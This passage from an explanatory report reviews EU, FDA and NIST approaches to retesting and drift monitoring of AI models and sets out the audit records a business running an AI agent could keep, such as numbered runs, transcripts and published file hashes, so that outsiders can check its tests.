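The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to requiring repeated tests. Under its safety chapter, developers that sign it carry out "lighter-touch" evaluations throughout a model's life, at trigger points they choose, which may depend on elapsed time, computing power or wider user access. Depending on the results, they have to broaden the assessment or carry out a full one. They also review their whole safety framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if, for example, a model's capabilities or tendencies have changed materially.

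These evaluations test the model rather than observe its use, so a developer could run them in a sandbox. But the code doesn't require a sandbox or a fixed set of tests, and the lighter evaluations don't have to follow the detailed standards in its Appendix 3. The chapter covers only models with "systemic risk", not the systems that other companies build on them, such as the shop's agent.

Signing the Code of Practice is optional. Developers can show in other ways that they meet the underlying legal duties, which the Commission has been able to enforce since 2 August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The code's transparency chapter covers the documentation that providers of general-purpose models must provide, partly so that companies building on a model can meet their own obligations (ETO AGORA, *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency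 Chapter*).

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices submit a *predetermined change control plan*. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make to an AI device, how it will develop, validate and introduce them, and what effects they may have. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new submission for each. *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (Yoo, 2025) dates the final guidance to 18 August 2025, after an earlier version in December 2024.

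The guidance consists of recommendations. Validation could take place in a sandbox, but the plan covers changes the manufacturer intends, so it is a poor safeguard against unplanned ones. The shop could still borrow the idea by agreeing in advance which prompt edits staff may make and which tests each edit must pass. Retesting would then no longer depend on somebody remembering to do it.

In March 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a report by Rao and colleagues as NIST AI 800-4. NIST's *New Report* describes its main contribution as documenting challenges and experts' views, drawn from three workshops and a literature review. The report sets no requirements. Practitioners had trouble detecting drift and establishing baselines, and they asked how frequent interventions affect drift detection. The question matters because a team that patches its prompt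 after every alarm may see steady scores while each new model is worse than the last.

The participants asked whether "continuous" monitoring really means continuous, and whether time, events or both should trigger it. They also asked who should monitor, who should repair a fault and who has the power to act on a finding. The report leaves these questions open. It cites separate continuous-monitoring requirements for US federal agencies in M-25-21, a White House budget office memorandum.

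Leading developers' promises vary in how much retesting they involve. Of the two mentioned earlier, Anthropic commits to testing after release through continuous evaluations on its production systems, while OpenAI's new sycophancy checks run before release. The shop would find it hard to enforce either promise unless its contract included it. It could ask its provider for a contract that guarantees notice of model changes, a minimum period before a model is retired and an answer when the shop reports a suspected change.

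### Records that an outsider could check

One workshop participant asked Rao and colleagues how anyone can trust companies' internal checks when so many compliance failures occur. An auditor, or a customer in a dispute, would need these records from the shop:

- the full configuration record for each run, with the time
- every version of the battery, with the scoring rule for each probe and the reason for each addition or removal
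- the test plan, with the number of probes, the false-alarm limit and the action thresholds, dated before the run
- a numbered list of all runs, including those that the shop stopped, discarded or repeated, with the reason
- complete transcripts, tool logs and random seeds, with a score for each probe
- the grader's version and instructions, and the results of human checks on its scores
- null tests, sandbox checklists and comparisons with live results
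- the method of sampling live requests, and the share of each kind
- each alarm, the suspected cause, the decision, who made it and the result of the retest

The numbered list guards against selective reporting, because an auditor who sees runs 14, 15 and 17 can ask what happened to run 16. Without it, the shop could run the battery three times and show the auditor only the best result. If the agent has become worse and the battery has 80% power, there is a 49% chance that at least one of the three runs shows no significant change. With the earlier 600-probe battery, which has 36% power, the chance is 95%.

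An auditor can also recalculate the totals, have a different grader rescore a random sample of transcripts, and repeat a run if the model is still available. Exact version names matter for repeat runs. The web interface that Chishti and colleagues used showed no fixed version identifiers, so nobody can now establish exactly which model versions they tested.

The shop may want to limit who sees its probes, since they could leak into training. It can publish a *cryptographic hash* of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and show the file itself only to the auditor. The auditor can then confirm that the probes and thresholds are the ones the shop fixed before the run. Someone outside the shop should hold the dated hashes, because the shop could backdate any it held itself. A matching hash shows that a file is unchanged, but not that its contents were true.

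Privacy limits what the shop can share. Pratt and Tanjaya, cited by Rao and colleagues, warn that activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent. Sandbox runs with invented customers avoid this problem, so an auditor can usually see more of them than of live conversations or replays. The agent, the tools and the provider may each keep their own logs, which Rao and colleagues found are hard to bring together, so the shop should give each run one identifier that appears in every log.

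The shop should start keeping these records before anything goes wrong. Samwald and colleagues note that the information behind a serious incident is often dispersed, and may be lost or overwritten before the company learns of it. Under the Digital Omnibus, the EU's AI Office can also order some companies to retain data and documents and to give it access to their systems. This power mainly covers systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into very large online platforms or search engines. The Office has five years to act on an infringement, counted from the day the infringement ends if it continues over time, so these companies should keep their test records for at least five years after they retire a version.
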